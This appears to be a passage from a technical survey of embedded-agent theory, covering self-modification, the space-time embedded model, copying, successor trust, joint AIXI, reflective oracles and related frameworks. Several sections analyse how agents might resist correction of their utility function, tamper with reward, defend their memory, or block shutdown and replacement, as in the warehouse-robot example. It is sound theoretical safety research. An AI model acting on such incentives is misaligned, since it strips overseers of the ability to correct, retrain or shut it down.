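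The hedonistic agent may end up much like Ring and Orseau's survival agent, but by changing its utility function rather than its inputs. In the worst case, the only thing left for it to do is stop anyone from changing the function back. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent could also not care whether it is shut down, and they leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

By Theorem 16, if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function, in all the situations it actually reaches. The proof starts with an optimal current policy that could choose a successor that would act worse after some percept. Because the agent gives every percept a positive probability, choosing this successor has a lower expected value than keeping the original policy, so an optimal policy won't choose it. The successor it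 does choose is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. They support the "if" with a theorem and the "only if" with the two designs that fail. Many ordinary learning algorithms do not meet these conditions, according to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). Model-free algorithms do not evaluate future scenarios by their current utility function, and off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning do not predict how a modification would change their later behaviour.

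Orseau and Ring's agents calculate value in the realistic way, but their reward-seeking agent still accepts the Simpleton Gambit. This is consistent with Theorem 16, which assumes that percepts do not depend on modifications, whereas the gambit rewards the agent for modifying itself. People can also reward an agent for modifying itself. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) argues that a rational agent should change its goals if others can see the change and will treat it so much better that the change serves its old goals.

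Theorem 16 does not cover the delusion box either. The chess agent won't rewrite its utility function, but it might tamper with the chess program to make the program report wins. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises later work on this kind of tampering by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, who use causal diagrams to identify when an agent has an incentive to interfere with its reward process and which designs remove that incentive.

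"Harmless" here means harmless according to the agent's initial utility function. If its designers got that function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. The agent may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility. The design that avoids hedonism therefore creates another route to self-preservation, one that doesn't require a delusion box.

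### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem requires an agent that optimises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this and consider an agent whose initial choice is only within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. A loss of $\delta$ that begins at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start. The agent can therefore set itself up to lose as much as

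$$\delta=\min\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\,\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

in expected value from step $t$ onwards, without exceeding its margin of error. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the possible loss is about 1 by step 23. By step 45 it is 10, which is everything the agent could have earned.

This is a worst case, though Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to it. Measured from the start, the loss never exceeds 0.1. The loss at later steps matters to people who care about those steps for their own sake and chose a discount factor only to make planning easier. Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous than imperfect optimisation. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.2, however long it runs.

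*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports simulations in which an agent of the realistic type fails to preserve its reward function. The incentive that Everitt and colleagues identified makes changes less likely, but in that design it does not rule them out.

A real agent also has no outside machine to predict what its successor will do. One answer is to require a proof that a change is good before the agent makes it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, find that such an agent's rules for reasoning about successors are hard to calibrate. Rules that are too strong become inconsistent, so the agent may approve obviously bad changes, while an agent whose rules are too weak cannot approve obviously good ones.

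Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no program that always reaches a decision can approve every real improvement and nothing else. For any such program, they construct an update that runs the program on the update's own code, then performs badly if the program approves it and well if the program rejects it. Limiting running time and the number of proposals makes the task solvable, but only for a score measured within those limits. They also construct a chain of updates in which the measured score rises at every step while the true score falls. An agent that approved each change by such a score could gradually lose its original aim without any single change looking like death.

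## Agents computed by their own environment

In Orseau and Ring's 2011 papers, a machine outside the world still runs the agent's program. Their 2012 paper, "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence", removes that machine. The environment now runs the program as well as storing it, so the environment's speed limits how fast the agent can think. They build the model from two older definitions of intelligence, neither of which can represent an agent's death.

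### Legg's measure and bounded optimality

AIXI is a single agent. Shane Legg used the same ingredients to give every agent a score. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) writes the score of a policy $\pi$ compactly as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ runs over the possible environments, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates $\mu$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the policy's expected total reward there. AIXI has the highest score. But the score ignores how long an agent takes to choose an action, and Orseau and Ring point out that a machine built to this definition would compute forever and never act.

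Stuart Russell had already dealt with computing time in 1995. His definition, bounded optimality, starts from a particular machine $M$ and asks for the best program that $M$ can run. At each step the machine runs the program for a fixed time, say a hundredth of a second. If the program has not produced an action by then, the machine sends a default action and the program continues its computation at the next step. The best program is

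$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi^M}\sum_{q}p(q)\,u(h(\pi,q)),$$

where $\Pi^M$ is the set of programs that run on $M$, $p(q)$ is the probability of environment $q$, $h(\pi,q)$ is the history that $\pi$ produces in $q$, and $u$ is the utility of that history.

Suppose one program needs five steps to find a move worth 1, and the default moves in the meantime are worth nothing. It averages 0.2 per step. A cruder program that finds a move worth 0.5 at every step averages 0.5, so it is better for this machine. On a machine five times as fast, the first program would be better.

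Orseau and Ring combine the two definitions. They weight environments as Legg does, limit the program to fixed memory and a fixed number of computing steps per interaction, and let it rewrite itself. A computer can run the best program by this definition, but cannot work out which program that is. The program is still immortal, because nothing in the environment can affect its memory or the machine it runs on.

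### Space embedding

The next stage moves the code and memory into the environment, which can then alter both. For the moment, an outside machine with unlimited power still runs the code. At each step, the current program $\pi_t$ outputs $a_t$, which contains an ordinary action and a proposal for the next program. The environment returns $o_t$, which contains an ordinary observation $o'_t$ and the program $\pi_{t+1}$ that will actually run. With $h_{1:t}$ for the history so far, the value is

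$$V(\pi_t,h_{<t})=\sum_{a_t}\pi_t(a_t\mid o'_{t-1})\sum_{o_t}\rho(o_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\big[\gamma_t\,u(h_{1:t})+V(\pi_{t+1},h_{1:t})\big].$$

The program receives only the latest observation, but it can store information about earlier ones in its own code, as long as the environment doesn't change that information.

Unlike AIXI, such an agent can predict that engineers will give it new sensors or faster code.

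In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) studied agents whose memory the environment can edit. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, they concluded that an agent cannot in general be certain whether something has modified its memory. The book suggests giving the agent a small secure memory that holds keys for checking the rest. Such an agent would have a reason to defend the secure memory, whatever its goal.

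### Why no program does best everywhere

An environment that can read the agent's code can also base rewards on that code. For any program $\pi$, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that at every step gives a reward of 0 to $\pi$ and 1 to any other program. In that environment $\pi$ always receives less reward than every other program, so no reward-seeking agent is asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments.

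Traps cause a similar problem for dualistic agents. If one environment permanently punishes an agent for going left on the first step and another punishes it for going right, no policy can do well in both. But those punishments depend on the agent's actions, whereas here a second program that takes exactly the same actions as $\pi$ would receive full reward. Rewriting itself would not help $\pi$ either, provided that the environment keeps a record of the agent's original program.

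The result rules out a program that is best in every environment, but a program can still be best on average. An environment that singles out one long program generally needs a description long enough to include that program, so an average weighted by simplicity gives such environments little influence.

### Space-time embedding

In the last stage, the environment also runs the code. The limit on computing steps disappears from the definition, because the environment now determines how much computation the agent gets. Actions and observations disappear as separate items too, since the environment can read from and write to the agent's memory directly. What remains is a sequence of programs, $\pi_1,\pi_2,\pi_3,\ldots$, and this definition:

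$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

- $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, including its code, its memory and anything the environment has written there.
- $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of these contents before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence up to and including step $t$.
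- $\Pi$ is the set of all possible contents.
- $\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the environment produces $\pi_t$ next. It covers the agent's own computation as well as anything that might interfere with it.
- $u(\pi_{1:t})$ is the utility at step $t$, a number from 0 to 1 that can depend on the whole sequence.
- $\gamma_t$ is the weight on step $t$, and the weights have a finite sum.
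- $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of starting programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits.
- $\pi^*$ is the starting program with the highest value.

The value of a starting program is the expected weighted sum of all later utilities, given that the world begins with that program in place.

AIXI's formula alternates between maximizing over actions and averaging over percepts. This formula maximizes only once, at the start, and then only averages. Once the program is running, the environment computes its choices, and $\rho$ already includes them. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whatever sets up $\pi_1$, such as a team of programmers, makes a genuine choice. The programmers are also part of the environment, so their choice results from earlier events in it.

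The limit $\tilde l$ is needed because, if nothing is known about the environment, the best starting program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret the limit as the largest number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. It applies only to the starting program $\pi_1$, which may later grow far longer if the environment has room.

### A heart in the Game of Life

The Game of Life is an endless grid of black and white cells. At each step, one rule updates every cell based on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use the Game of Life as an example of a world that can carry out any computation, including an agent's.

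In Orseau and Ring's example, the starting program is a square of cells, 100 cells wide if $\tilde l$ is 10,000. They call a critical pattern within the square the agent's heart. Utility is 1 at each step while the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may come from outside and destroy the heart. The rule is deterministic, but nobody knows what the surrounding cells contain, so the heart's survival is uncertain.

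In an invented example where one step stands for many ticks, one starting program builds a simple wall, and its heart has a 95% chance of surviving each step. A second starting program learns to detect gliders and deflect them. Its heart has only an 80% chance of surviving each of the first two steps, while the program is learning, but a 99% chance of surviving each step after that.

Let the first step after the start have a weight of 1 and each later step 0.9 times the weight of the one before. The wall is then worth $0.95/(1-0.9\times0.95)=6.55$. The glider detector is worth

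$$0.8+0.9\times0.64+\frac{0.9^2\times0.64\times0.99}{1-0.9\times0.99}=6.08.$$

| Starting program | Survival chance per step | Value at a discount factor of 0.9 | Value at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 95% | 6.55 | 15.97 |
| Glider detector | 80% twice, then 99% | 6.08 | 32.64 |

A designer who discounts heavily should choose the wall. At a discount factor of 0.99, the glider detector is worth about twice as much as the wall, despite the early danger.

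The wall need not contain anything that represents a wish to survive. Orseau and Ring note that the utility function and the weights are part of the definition of value and may appear nowhere in the best program. An inert block of cells could be the best program if nothing else protected the heart equally well.

### Death depends on what the utility function tracks

The value equation has no symbol for death. In the example, the destruction of the heart works like a death state with zero reward, but only because the utility function depends on the heart. If a later collision rebuilt the heart, utility would return to 1 and the death would have been temporary.

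Under other utility functions, different events count as the loss. Suppose a third program tries to move its heart to a quiet part of the grid during the first step. It succeeds with probability 0.9, in which case no glider ever reaches the heart. A fourth program breaks up its own square, including the heart, to start a spreading pattern that covers more than a million cells from the third step on. At a discount factor of 0.9, the values are as follows.

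| Starting program | Utility for the heart in its original cells | Utility for the heart anywhere | Utility for over a million live cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 6.55 | 6.55 | 0 |
| Mover | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Spreader | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

The mover dies on its first step under the first utility function but is the best of the three at staying alive under the second. The third function favours a program that destroys itself at once. The survival agent that Ring and Orseau defined in 2011 corresponds here to one choice of $u$ among many.

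The choice of utility function also determines whether shutdown is a loss. Suppose a warehouse robot delivers parcels worth 0.8 per step, and after two steps its engineers want to replace its program with one that delivers 0.95 per step. If utility counts deliveries by whatever program is running, a starting program that allows the replacement is worth 9.2 and one that prevents it is worth 8. If utility is 1 only while the original code runs, allowing the replacement is worth 1.9 and preventing it is worth 10. Even when utility counts deliveries, the robot may resist a worse replacement. If the new program would deliver only 0.5 per step, allowing it would be worth 5.6, compared with 8 for preventing it, so the best starting program would resist.

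### Drift, replacement and copying

If the heart drifts across the grid, it is hard to say where the agent is. Orseau and Ring warn that the boundary between agent and environment may blur as soon as the two interact. After the first steps, $\pi_t$ may be no more than the part of the world that the utility function examines. That part can be the whole grid, even though the starting program had to fit into its square.

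Lewandowski and colleagues give an exact condition for when a group of input, output and internal cells is an agent in the ordinary sense. If the surrounding cells that affect the internal ones are exactly the input cells, the group is equivalent to a policy with a memory, and the rest of the grid is its environment. This condition defines the agent's boundary but doesn't test whether the agent has died. The cells in the definition are fixed, so a pattern that drifts away moves outside its formal boundary. If a glider wrecks the pattern, the wreckage still meets the condition.

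Gradual replacement causes no difficulty for a utility function that tracks only the heart. If the heart takes up 20 by 20 cells of a 100 by 100 square, the environment can rewrite the other 96% of the program without reducing utility. A designer who thinks of the agent as its memories or its way of deciding would have to include those in the utility function.

Copying is harder, because one agent may have several futures. *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (Orseau, 2014) studies copying in a simpler model, where programs occupy numbered slots and the environment can copy or delete them. The slots can represent computers or robot bodies, and an outside machine runs the programs. Orseau compares a "contentist" agent, which counts the rewards of all its copies, with a "locationist" agent, which counts only the rewards in its own slot.

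In the first experiment, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of $R'$ or let the environment move it to another slot for a reward of $R$. If a contentist knows the environment, it moves whenever $R$ is larger. The locationist never moves if staying gives it any reward, because it places no value on rewards in the new slot.

The second experiment separates copying from deletion. The environment puts a copy in a new slot, where it receives $R$. The original stays behind, receives 0, and is deleted one step later. The contentist gives each of the two half the weight. If it always accepts, its value $V$ satisfies $V=\tfrac12R+\tfrac12\gamma V$, so $V=R/(2-\gamma)$. Always refusing is worth $R'/(1-\gamma)$. It therefore accepts only if

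$$R>\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,R'.$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for copying must be more than 11 times the reward for staying, and at 0.99 more than 101 times. A copy that exists for only one extra step makes this much difference because the agent gives it half the weight every time. Orseau calls the equal weighting arbitrary, but some such weighting is necessary because the total value could be infinite if every copy counted in full and the number of copies doubled at each step.

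The usual AIXI accepts after a suitable history if $R$ exceeds $R'$ by any fixed margin. Its memories come only from copies that survived, and each of those received the reward, so it never expects to be the one that is deleted. The same selection effect makes AIXI's estimated risk of death fall as it survives. If both choices give the same reward, a locationist that has to learn which slot it is in can be locked into a pattern. Once it has been forced to follow one computable pattern of copying and staying for long enough, it keeps to that pattern forever. It counts only futures in which it has always remained in its own slot, and changing the pattern might take it out of that slot.

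The contentist and the locationist can agree on every fact about what the environment will do and still disagree about whose rewards count, which no observation can settle. A designer using the space-time model also has to answer that question to write the utility function.

### Too few assumptions

Wyeth and Hutter accept that the space-time model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. The heart example partly supports their doubt, because the equation ranked the wall and the glider detector only after someone had invented their survival chances, and it did not help find either design.

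"Ethical Artificial Intelligence" identifies $\rho$ as the difficulty. Unlike AIXI's definition, the space-time model makes no assumptions about what the agent observes, so it contains no method for learning $\rho$. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into $\rho$. They also concede that their model may be a step back from Russell's for AI with a narrow task, because it hides the loop of action and observation.

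The book's own proposal brings back actions and observations and has the agent learn a model of itself. The agent learns from its past how much value followed each kind of action, so its estimates can reflect the benefits of more computing power or better protection. But, like AIXI, it can learn about damage only from cases in its own history that it survived.

Lewandowski and colleagues, who note that Orseau and Ring did not consider learning with limited capacity, get stronger results by assuming more. In their model, each part of the world changes according to its immediate surroundings, as in the Game of Life, so an agent has only as much capacity as its internal cells provide. They propose that an agent should maximise "interactivity", which measures how much its past behaviour helps to predict complex future behaviour. They prove that capacity limits interactivity and that, under a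 version based on the agent's own prediction errors, an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. Although this objective does not mention survival, it would often give an agent a reason to stay intact, because a wrecked pattern that never changes again has a very simple future and therefore almost no interactivity.

### Trusting a successor

AIXI assumes that its future self will keep maximising expected reward. An agent that uses the space-time model cannot assume this, because its future self is part of the environment. Fallenstein and Soares asked how such an agent could convince itself that a successor will act well.

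One model gives an agent a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component suggests an alternative, with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high. The agent acts on the suggestion only if it verifies the proof. It can also consider replacing its own program. The model includes a chance that the boundary between agent and environment is about to break down, and assigns that case a separate expected utility, so the calculation can include the agent's destruction.

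Suppose the agent considers a successor of the same design. From the successor's code, it can show that the successor will either take its fallback action or find a proof that another action is at least as good. The agent also needs the principle that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same logical theory as the agent, that theory must prove that its own theorems are true. For the statement 0 = 1, this means proving that the theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. If the designers add the principle as an axiom anyway, the theory becomes inconsistent and can prove that any action is at least as good as the fallback. If they leave it out, the agent cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite by this argument. This second outcome is called the Löbian obstacle, after a related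 theorem by Martin Löb.

Too much trust in its successors can lead an agent to postpone its goal forever. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or prove that the button will still get pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every successor reasons in the same way, and the button is never pressed. An agent with a standard theory cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button and avoids this procrastination paradox.

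Fallenstein and Soares describe two partial solutions. In one, each successor uses a slightly weaker theory than its predecessor, so the predecessor can prove that the successor's theory is reliable. An agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself seven times. The other solution uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which can be used to prove the next one reliable, but only for statements of a restricted form. The statement that the agent never destroys the world can qualify, because a computer can check it for each finite stretch of time. The agent can then rewrite itself indefinitely, though they still regard the general problem as open.

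The difficulty remains even if the agent doesn't require formal proof. An earlier proposal that used probabilities instead of proofs ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

### Orseau and Ring's answer on self-reference

Orseau and Ring anticipated part of this problem in 2012. An embedded agent that calculates the consequences of its actions also changes its environment by calculating, so the calculation has to account for itself. They argue that their definition avoids this issue because it computes the value of each possible starting program under the constraints of the environment and selects the program with the highest value. The selected program may reason about itself well, badly or not at all, depending on what is best in its environment. In the button example, a program that waits forever would score 0.

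This works as a defence of the definition, which compares programs from outside and does not require any of them to understand themselves. It is less helpful to anyone who has to find the best program from inside the world. Fallenstein and Soares observe that a self-improving agent choosing its next version is in the programmers' position and has to predict a program that may be at least as capable as itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* starts from this inside view, with an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

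## Agents that treat their own actions as part of the world

The space-time model gives up the division between actions and percepts. The models below take a more modest approach to embeddedness. They keep the division, but the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, usually with the same hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses, by contrast, take its actions as inputs and predict only its percepts.

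### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's universal predictor $M$ to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$. To find out what an action would lead to, the agent conditions on the action as if it had already seen itself take it:

$$\xi^U(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{M(h_{<t}a_te_t)}{M(h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

Joint AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under these probabilities.

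This makes the agent's own action evidence about the world. Suppose a robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses about a ramp. Under the first, the ramp is safe and robots of its type take it 90% of the time. Under the second, each trip has a 10% chance of destroying the robot, and such robots take the ramp only 30% of the time because their engineers knew about the danger. Ordinary AIXI would estimate the risk of the next trip at 5%. Joint AIXI first updates on its own action of taking the ramp, which raises the weight of the safe hypothesis to 75% and lowers the estimated risk to 2.5%.

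Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of evidential decision theory, in which an action's value depends on what it would indicate about the world as well as what it would cause, whereas in causal decision theory only the effects count. The robot's inference is reasonable if its choice reflects what the engineers knew. But if the choice comes from the robot's own calculation of value, the ramp looks safer merely because the robot is considering it.

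### An environment that copies the last action

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. AIXI's usual mixture learns this rule whatever the agent does, because this environment is one of its hypotheses.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn to predict its rewards. Building on Lattimore and colleagues' result about copied bits, Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, the probability its model assigns to the full sequence of correct rewards falls to zero. Even small errors can cause this if they keep recurring, because the product of the probabilities is zero whenever the model gives the correct reward a probability of 90% or less at infinitely many steps.

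The theorem lets an adversary choose the actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume this because joint AIXI's real choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, which makes it hard to prove anything useful about them. But the adversary's sequence has to be uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce it. The best policy in the copying environment is to choose 1 every time, which would produce an unbroken string of 1s that the predictor learns easily. Whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments is still an open question.

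The theorem also has little bearing on deployed agents. If an ordinary program interacts with a computable environment, some program in Solomonoff's mixture generates the same history with the same probabilities, so $M$ would learn to predict it. But a deployed agent could use only an approximation of $M$, which might not learn as well.

Wyeth and Hutter describe a variant that avoids the failure by judging its hypotheses only on how well they predicted the percepts. It can learn the copying environment whatever sequence of actions it takes. The robot would no longer treat having taken the ramp as evidence for one hypothesis over another.

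Another repair keeps the original definition and applies Solomonoff normalisation. The normalised model learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the history never ends. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question remains open.

### What normalisation does to the chance of death

Assuming that the history never ends rules out death in advance. If missing probability is read as the chance of death, normalisation also turns every risky environment into a safe one. The repair that lets joint AIXI learn the copying environment therefore removes the agent's built-in way of representing an end to the history, though the agent could still predict a death state.

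Even without normalisation, joint AIXI ignores part of the missing probability. A joint history can end before a percept or before an action. Ending before an action is the natural way to represent the anvil problem, in which the camera shows the anvil falling and the computer then breaks before it can send another command. But the formula for $\xi^U$ divides by the probability that the action occurs, which removes every program that stopped before the action.

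For example, suppose the output has a 10% chance of stopping before the next action and, if it continues, a 10% chance of stopping before the percept after that. The total chance of stopping is 19%, but joint AIXI plans as if it were 10%, because it evaluates its next action on the assumption that it will be able to act. Wyeth and Hutter do not discuss this consequence of the definition.

### Reflective oracles

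AIXI cannot appear in its own hypotheses because they are computable and it is not. One way around this uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer. An ordinary oracle answers questions about programs that have no oracle, so an agent that uses one is again too complex for its own hypotheses. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can use that same oracle. Each question is whether the probability that a given program outputs 1 is greater than some number $p$.

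A program that can query an oracle about its own output can create a paradox. In an example from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a program queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to choose its answer by a fair coin toss, which makes the probability exactly one half. Reflective oracles may randomise in borderline cases like this one, and their inventors proved that such oracles exist.

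With a reflective oracle, a version of AIXI can include itself and other agents of the same kind in its hypotheses. Because those hypotheses now include the process that produces its actions, there is no reason to treat the actions as if an adversary chose them. At least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach, but it still has unlimited computing power, and they do not know how it would deal with improving itself.

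The oracle must also handle programs that may never produce an output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever without output.

| Treatment of the program | Probability of 1 | Probability of 0 | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it is | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Solomonoff normalisation | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Reflective oracle | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 |

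The oracle can divide the missing 0.2 of probability between the outputs in any way. This makes no difference for programs that always produce an output, and reflective AIXI still learns computable environments. But if the lack of output was meant to represent death, the oracle has replaced death with ordinary percepts. If the outputs are rewards, the expected reward could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, depending on how the oracle happens to divide the 0.2. Reflective AIXI can therefore represent itself as a process in the world, but it can represent the end of that process only as a state in which percepts continue.

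### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own behaviour with a separate mixture of policies. It plans only one step ahead, estimating the value of taking each possible action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts, and it takes the action with the highest value. As the self-model learns that the agent regularly improves on its predicted behaviour, it starts to predict those improvements. Planning one step on top of a predicted one-step planner amounts to planning two steps, and so on, so the agent may end up behaving as if it planned ahead without limit.

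Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under certain conditions. They expected all but a few exotic sets of hypotheses to meet these conditions. "Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence" disproves that expectation by showing that for some choices of environment and universal computer, Self-AIXI never reaches the best policy, even if its own policy is among its hypotheses.

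The probabilities that Self-AIXI's policy hypotheses assign to its next action may sum to less than one, and the missing probability could represent a crash of its own program. But its beliefs about itself and about the environment are independent, so percepts change only the weights of its environment hypotheses, and actions change only the weights of its policy hypotheses. Seeing an identical robot burn out would therefore not change the weights of its policy hypotheses.

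### Universes that contain the agent

"Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence", published in November 2025, replaces Self-AIXI's two mixtures with one. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a single program that prints the agent's actions and percepts in turn. The agent treats both as evidence, as it does in joint AIXI. But these programs can consult an oracle, so the agent's hypotheses can include the true universe with the agent in it. The agent's predictions of its percepts and of its own actions then converge to the truth.

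Weighting universes by simplicity gives more weight to those whose parts share code. Suppose two robots each need a 1,000-bit program. A universe that runs the same program in both needs about 1,000 fewer bits than one that runs two unrelated programs, so its initial weight is about $2^{1000}$ times as large. The paper proves that this weighting always links beliefs about the agent to beliefs about its surroundings, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong.

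The paper uses this link mainly to explain cooperation. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. The link could also help address the complaint that AIXI cannot learn about its own vulnerability from what happens to others. An agent that suspects it shares code with another robot could treat that robot's crash as a warning about its own program, though the paper does not apply the link this way.

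An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can also be misled. If it believes that any deviation from its usual behaviour is a sign that it lives in a universe with very low rewards, it will never deviate and so never discover the mistake. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy and any environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy look best. The policy could always resist shutdown, for example, or always accept it.

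The paper discusses the agent's end only briefly. A universe's program may halt or loop forever before it prints the next action or percept. The paper suggests assigning the missing probability to a special token meaning that the universe, including the agent, has ceased to exist. It has no token for the death of one agent in a universe that continues. In the version with several agents, every agent acts at every step, so a modeller could represent a robot's destruction in a working warehouse by giving the robot unchanging percepts and actions that no longer have any effect.

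Whether even the token gets any probability depends on the oracle. A reflective oracle fills in the missing probability. The paper also constructs an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, whose oracle answers questions about the agent's own predictions and leaves the missing probability unassigned. But all agents that use this alternative must start with the same weights on their hypotheses, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so it can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

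Beyond those steps, the agent assumes it will act as its self-model predicts. This affects how it accounts for the chance that it will never act again. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step, the discount factor is 0.9, and the universe has a 5% chance of stopping before each later action. If nothing after the stop has any value, the expected discounted reward totals 6.90.

| Steps the agent plans ahead | Its estimate of the future's value |
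|---|---|
| 1 | 6.90 |
| 10 | 8.80 |
| No limit | 10 |

The one-step planner gets the right answer because its self-model includes the chance that it will not act. When an agent plans a step, it assumes it will be there to make its best choice, instead of using the self-model's prediction. The paper's agents with the new oracle plan further ahead as time goes on, so they would ignore more and more of the risk that they will not act.

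Genewein and colleagues write that this framework addresses AIXI's inability to consider itself embedded in its environment. It gives the agent hypotheses that include the agent itself, but it has no theory of what value the agent's own end should have.

### Agents with limited capacity

The agents in these models reason in ways that no real computer can. Work from December 2025 by Lewandowski and colleagues starts instead from an agent whose internal cells limit its capacity. The agent is an automaton with two functions, a policy that computes outputs from the inputs and internal state, and a learning rule that updates the internal state.

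In the Game of Life, the environment is larger than any agent in it. An agent with 100 internal cells has at most $2^{100}$ internal states, and there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot produce.

The agent's objective, interactivity, depends on its own actions as well as its observations. If $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a sequence, interactivity is

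$$K(\text{future behaviour})-K(\text{future behaviour}\mid\text{past behaviour}).$$

An agent that will output 1,000 zeros scores almost nothing because its future is simple. An agent that will output 1,000 random bits also scores almost nothing, because its past doesn't help to predict them. An agent that will repeat 1,000 random bits from its past scores about 1,000.

No program can compute $K$ in general, so the experiments measured prediction errors instead. An agent scored well if its errors were much smaller than they would have been had it stopped learning. Lewandowski and colleagues removed the outside world and let the agent observe only its own actions. A policy using a deep linear network, which has no nonlinear steps between its layers, learned to produce slowly changing waves that it could keep learning to predict. Deeper networks scored higher. A policy with ReLU, a common nonlinear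 step, failed to produce any predictable pattern, and its score collapsed.

An agent can thus lose the ability to keep adapting even when it controls all its own inputs and nothing has damaged it. Lewandowski and colleagues define how the automaton works while its functions are in place but not how it could be destroyed, so this is not a model of death.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) is a more radical approach that Wyeth and Hutter mention but leave aside. Kosoy starts from the idea that hypotheses about percepts put the observer at the centre of the world. For example, "the laws of physics change when the camera goes black" is a fairly short hypothesis in terms of percepts, even though a towel over a lens has no special place in physics. Kosoy's agent instead has hypotheses about physical states and the results of computations, and it locates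 itself by working out where in the universe its code is running.

In this theory, an agent infers whether a program is running from how much the physical world depends on the program's output. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The two distributions differ by 0.7, so the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 0.7. The test works only if the agent does not already know the output and has not settled on a single probability for it. The agent therefore uses sets of probability distributions, similar to credal sets, and judges each policy by its worst case.

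In this theory, the agent is dead once the universe stops running its code on any further history. After that, what the code would have done next has no physical effect.

The theory can establish that the universe runs a particular computation, but never that it doesn't, because a more detailed look at the world might reveal more computations. Together with the worst-case rule, this leads to the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make an outcome worse.

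| Experiences the universe is known to run | Value the designer intended | Value the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −3 |
| Red room | 5 | 2 |
| Green room | −3 | −3 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Because the agent cannot rule out an undetected green room, it values the red room alone no more highly than both rooms together, and it treats having no experiences as just as bad as the green room.

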